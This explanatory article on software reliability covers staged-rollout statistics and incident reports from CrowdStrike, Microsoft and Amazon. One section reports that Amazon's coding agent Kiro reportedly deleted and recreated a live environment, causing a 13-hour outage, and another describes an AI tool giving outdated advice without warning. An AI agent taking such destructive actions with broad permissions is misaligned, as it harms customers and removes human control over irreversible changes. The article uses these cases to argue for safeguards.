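People tend to get the same items wrong too. Beaumaster and Schrater analyzed existing data in which people had labelled images, judged emotions in video clips or forecast world events. Three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent for the images, and 2.7 times as often for the other two tasks. Much of this is probably because some items are hard for everyone.

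Forecasters who had received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than pairs from different teams. People may not have joined teams at random, so seeing the other forecasts isn't necessarily the cause. Still, a software team that wants two independent opinions can easily avoid the risk by hiding each reviewer's comments from the other until both have finished.

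## Staged rollout and what incident reports show

Some mistakes get past every reviewer and test. A team can still limit the harm with a staged rollout, releasing a new version to a small share of users first and to more only if measurements stay normal. This suits unexpected mistakes because the team can notice that something is going wrong without having to recognize the mistake in the code.

### From the first group to everyone

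A typical rollout has six steps:

1. The team sends a small share of traffic, say 1%, to the new version. Engineers call this first group a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas.
2. The system measures things like failed requests, crashes and response times in the first group.
3. It compares these figures with those of the old version over the same period. Yesterday's figures would be a worse guide, because traffic changes from day to day.
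4. The team sets a threshold in advance for how large a difference is acceptable.
5. If the difference exceeds the threshold, the system automatically returns the first group to the old version. People can look for the cause afterwards.
6. Otherwise, the new version goes to a larger share of users, and the comparison starts again.

### What a 1% stage can detect

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day and the first stage covers 1% of them for one day, or 10,000 requests. The old version fails on about 1 request in 1,000 for ordinary reasons such as dropped connections, so the team expects about 10 failures. If the new version has a fault that makes another 1 request in 1,000 fail, the team should see about 20.

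If failures are independent, the standard deviation of their count is about the square root of the average. For an average of 10, that is about 3.2, so 20 failures is about 3 standard deviations above average. A sound version would have 20 or more failures in only about 0.35% of such stages.

If a sound version averages 10 failures a day and a faulty one averages 20, a one-day stage with a threshold of 20 failures misses the fault 47% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 17 catches the fault 78% of the time, but raises a false alarm in about 2.7% of stages with a sound version. A four-day stage works better because the averages rise to 40 and 80, so a threshold of 60 catches the fault about 99% of the time and rarely raises a false alarm.

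If the normal failure rate is b and a fault adds a rate f, the excess after n requests is f√(n/b) standard deviations. A fault ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as many requests to stand out as clearly. The table shows what happens as the rollout widens, with one day at each stage.

| Share of traffic | Normal failures | Excess from a 1-in-1,000 fault | Excess from a 1-in-10,000 fault | Chance that a 1-in-1,000,000 fault appears at all |
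|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3.2 SD | 0.3 SD | 1% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 SD | 1.0 SD | 10% |
| 50% | 500 | 22 SD | 2.2 SD | 39% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 32 SD | 3.2 SD | 63% |

The 1-in-10,000 fault doesn't reach 3 standard deviations until everyone has had the new version for a day. The 1-in-1,000,000 fault probably won't appear in the first stage, and if it did, nobody would notice one more failure among ten. That is a nuisance if one page a day needs reloading, but serious if one customer a day loses their records.

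Counting failures by type makes some faults much easier to see. Suppose a fault breaks five refunds in the first stage, raising the total from 10 failures to 15. A total that high would occur by chance in about one stage in 12. But if refunds normally account for only 0.5 failures in that much traffic, five or more refund failures would occur by chance in only about one stage in 6,000. However, each extra measurement can also raise a false alarm. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 0.35% false-alarm rate, about 7% of releases with no fault would trigger at least one.

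### Measurements, time and reversal

These counts don't include wrong answers that raise no alarm. The function that loses 4 cents when seven payees share 100.00 would return an answer every time, so the error rate would stay normal. To catch the mistake, the team would have to measure whether the answers are right, for example by checking that the payments add up to the total. It could also run a differential test on live requests, comparing the two versions' answers while showing users only the old version's. Somebody has to choose these measurements, so a rollout can still miss mistakes that nobody expected.

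Some faults appear only under particular conditions, no matter how many requests a stage handles. A one-day stage on a Sunday won't include Monday morning's traffic or the end-of-month accounts, so a stage should at least cover the normal cycle of use. Even a long stage can miss a fault that appears only when total traffic is unusually heavy. Sending extra traffic to a few servers is a better test for that kind of fault.

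The harm done before a release is reversed is roughly the share of users exposed multiplied by the failure rate, the traffic and the delay. If a service gets nearly 700 requests a minute and the new version fails on every request it handles, releasing it to 1% of users produces about 7 failures a minute and reaches a threshold of 20 in about three minutes. Releasing it to everyone would produce nearly 700 failures a minute.

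The team also has to be able to roll back a release. If the new version saves data in a format that the old one can't read, rolling back may cause a second failure. The team can avoid this by first releasing a version that reads both formats and starting to write the new format later. The rollback mechanism should still work when the new version has crashed.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. Between software releases, the company sends out content files that specify what kinds of attack Falcon looks for. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, these files didn't go through the same internal tests and reviews as the software. On 19 July 2024, one of them crashed the Windows computers that ran it.

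CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in software the company had released in February. The definition of a new detection feature listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm while the content files had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field. The July file specified a value there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st input, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

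Several checks had missed the mismatch:

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the software | Nothing compared the number of inputs in the definition and the code |
| 12 automated test cases | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test | The test file matched any possible value |
| Earlier content files | None used the 21st field |
| Validator for new content files | It checked files against the definition, which listed 21 inputs |

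The validator's approval was misleading in the same way as tests that mock an invented service. The validator confirmed that the file matched the definition, but it did not test the code that would run the file.

A staged rollout of the July file would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The crash occurred the next time Windows sent a certain kind of notification and needed no rare input, so even a first group of 100 computers should have been enough. CrowdStrike concluded that each such update should go out in stages. It added canary testing, rollout to successively larger groups with a waiting period after each, and rollback if problems appear. Customers can now also choose when and where to install these updates.

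Staging the February release would not have helped, because the fault had no effect until a content file used the 21st field. A team therefore has to stage code and any configuration or data files that can change what a program does.

Getting about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations back online took until 29 July. Falcon's kernel driver loads early during startup, so some machines may have crashed again before they could fetch a corrected file. Staged rollout is especially important for this kind of software because a bad update is so hard to reverse.

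None of CrowdStrike's six findings involves AI-written code or describes what human reviewers saw. But the mismatch would have been hard to spot without comparing the definition with the code that supplied the inputs.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online and many other Microsoft 365 services failed worldwide. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, with problems in more than 70 countries.

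Unlike CrowdStrike, Microsoft had used a staged rollout. The fault came from a fix for its gateway servers, which handle users' connections to the services. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna as saying that the company released the fix over several weeks starting in July, and that it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

The fault was lock contention, in which many tasks wait for the same resource. It was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores. The tests also used different traffic.

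According to Microsoft's final report (2026), reduced capacity, extra traffic from Teams and the North American peak together exposed the fault. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of service while Microsoft deployed a new version of the software, and that a routing problem then moved Teams traffic to the gateways that Exchange Online used, about 15 hours before the outage began.

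Suppose a fault makes a server stop responding when it receives more than 150 requests a second. If 100 servers share 10,000 requests a second at the busiest hour, each handles about 100, so the fault could go unnoticed during months of normal operation.

| Conditions | Requests per second on each server |
|---|---|
| Busiest hour | 100 |
| Busiest hour, 14 servers out of service | 116 |
| Busiest hour, 3,000 extra requests from Teams | 130 |
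| Both problems, at a quieter hour with 70% of the traffic | 106 |
| Both problems, at the busiest hour | 151 |

Only the last row exceeds the limit. Once 10 of the remaining 86 servers stop, the other 76 each have to handle 171 requests a second, so they are likely to stop too. The real servers failed in a similar cascade when the system redirected traffic to those still working. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive.

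A longer rollout would have caught the fault only if it had lasted until these conditions coincided. Overloading a few of the newest servers in a test might have revealed the fault much sooner. A reviewer would have had trouble predicting it from the code because it depended on the hardware and traffic. Lamanna doesn't mention code review in the account ITPro quotes.

Other safeguards failed or worked only partly. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that a separate problem stopped isolation between groups of servers from containing the damage. Teams and some other services could switch to another gateway and recovered earlier than Exchange Online, which couldn't switch.

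Reversal was slow, too. Lamanna said that Microsoft's usual methods couldn't quickly undo a change that was several months old, so engineers had to build a new update that restored the earlier code. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), each server needed five steps:

1. Take it out of service.
2. Restart it.
3. Apply the patch.
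4. Restart it again.
5. Return it to service.

The first reversal, on part of the capacity, came 15 hours after the outage began. Restored servers also risked failing again because so much traffic was waiting for them. To be able to reverse old changes, a team has to practise doing so after the rollout has ended, including with most of its servers down.

Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI tooling caused the outage. There is no evidence here of an AI-specific mistake, or of reviewers missing one.

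The outage also exposed a conflict between careful rollout and fast repair. IBTimes UK reports that in a separate incident, Microsoft took five to six days to get an urgent fix to all its servers. One executive has set a goal of safely deploying urgent security fixes worldwide within an hour of detection. In the service with 1,000,000 requests a day, running a fix on 1% of traffic for the full hour would cover only about 417 requests. A fault that affects 1 request in 1,000 would have a 34% chance of appearing at least once, so the team would mostly be checking for severe faults.

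### When the rollout system fails

The software that manages a rollout can have bugs too. In September 2020, a faulty update stopped many people from logging in to Microsoft services for about three hours, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020).

TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* quotes Microsoft as saying that an update normally goes first to a test group with no customer data, then to Microsoft's own staff, and then to customers, passing through five groups over several days. In this incident, a dormant fault kept the rollout system from correctly reading where to send the update, and the update went to all the groups at once.

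A team could test whether its staged rollout stops bad changes by occasionally releasing a harmless change designed to fail a measurement. If the change reaches the second group, the safeguard isn't working.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Even a perfect rollout system is not enough if restoring the old version doesn't repair the damage. Suppose an agent writes a job that deletes abandoned accounts, and the job wrongly includes 1 in 1,000 active ones. A first stage that covers 10,000 active accounts would delete about ten customers' records. Restoring the old version would protect the remaining customers but wouldn't bring those records back.

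An agent with access to a live database can also bypass the release process. It could delete every account with one command, and there would be no first 1% to observe. Teams therefore need other precautions for such actions:

- The agent's account should have only the permissions that its task requires. An agent that needs to read customer records to investigate a bug shouldn't be able to delete them.
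- Backups should be somewhere the agent can't change them, and the team should practise restoring them.
- The system can hide deleted data for, say, 30 days before removing it, which makes the deletion reversible for that time.
- For actions that must be permanent, a person should approve the exact command beforehand and see how many records it would affect.

Requiring a person to approve commands has the same weakness as code review, since someone who has approved 50 harmless commands may not read the next one closely. Limited permissions don't depend on a reviewer's attention, but approval does, so it probably works best for actions rare enough to be read carefully.

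### Kiro and AWS, December 2025

A disputed outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows why permissions matter. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report, based on people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used.

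Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames user error and a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem.

A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The spokesperson explained how the action was possible but did not clearly deny that Kiro carried it out. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

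Both accounts could be largely true, since Kiro may have chosen a destructive action that narrower permissions could have blocked. If it did choose to delete a working environment to make a routine change, many engineers might find that mistake unexpected. But the evidence for the choice comes from anonymous sources, while Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the permissions, so the agent's role in the harm is plausible but not established. Limiting the permissions would have been a sensible precaution either way, because it doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do.

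### Amazon's retail outages in 2026

Amazon has acknowledged that an AI tool was involved in a different incident, which affected its retail business. In a statement about several outages of its website and app, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It still described the cause as unrelated to AI, and said its systems had allowed the engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have.

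This is the clearest case here of an AI mistake contributing to harm, because the operator confirms that the advice was wrong and that somebody acted on it. It fits the definition of overreliance. The mistake was not especially strange, since a new employee could also have trusted an old wiki page. But an engineer who asks a colleague might expect them to know that a page is out of date, and the tool may not have warned them that it was.

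Amazon's statement identifies one missing safeguard, a limit on how far one engineer's error could spread. It doesn't describe what, if anything, a second person checked.

The evidence that AI-written code caused Amazon's outages is weak. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* (2026) describes a Financial Times report on a briefing note that linked recent incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes". It also mentions a six-hour disruption of the main shopping site, which Amazon attributed to a faulty code deployment. But Amazon says none of the incidents it reviewed involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims.

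The Financial Times reported that, in response to the incidents, senior engineers at Amazon would have to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. Such a rule might help catch mistakes that take more experience to spot, but senior engineers can also miss mistakes that look like good work.

### Why surveys of AI-caused outages are weak evidence

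Companies that sell testing or monitoring tools sometimes survey engineers about outages caused by AI-written code. These companies have an interest in finding problems that their products address, and engineers who have had such an outage may be more likely to respond. Respondents may also not know what caused an outage. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause of one interruption even after an investigation, so a respondent's recollection is unlikely to establish the cause of another.

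Even accurate survey answers can mislead when AI writes a lot of the code. Suppose code changes cause five outages a year at a company, AI writes 30% of the changes, and those changes are no riskier than the others. The chance that at least one of the outages came from an AI-written change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In a survey of similar companies, 83% could then report an outage from AI-written code, even though AI hadn't increased the number of outages.

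The share of outages that involve AI-written code depends partly on how many of the changes are AI-written. At the company that labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, about 90% of the outages from code changes would involve AI-labelled code if every change were equally risky. To show that AI-written changes are riskier, a survey would need to compare outages per change for AI and human authors on work of similar difficulty, and few engineers could give those figures from memory.
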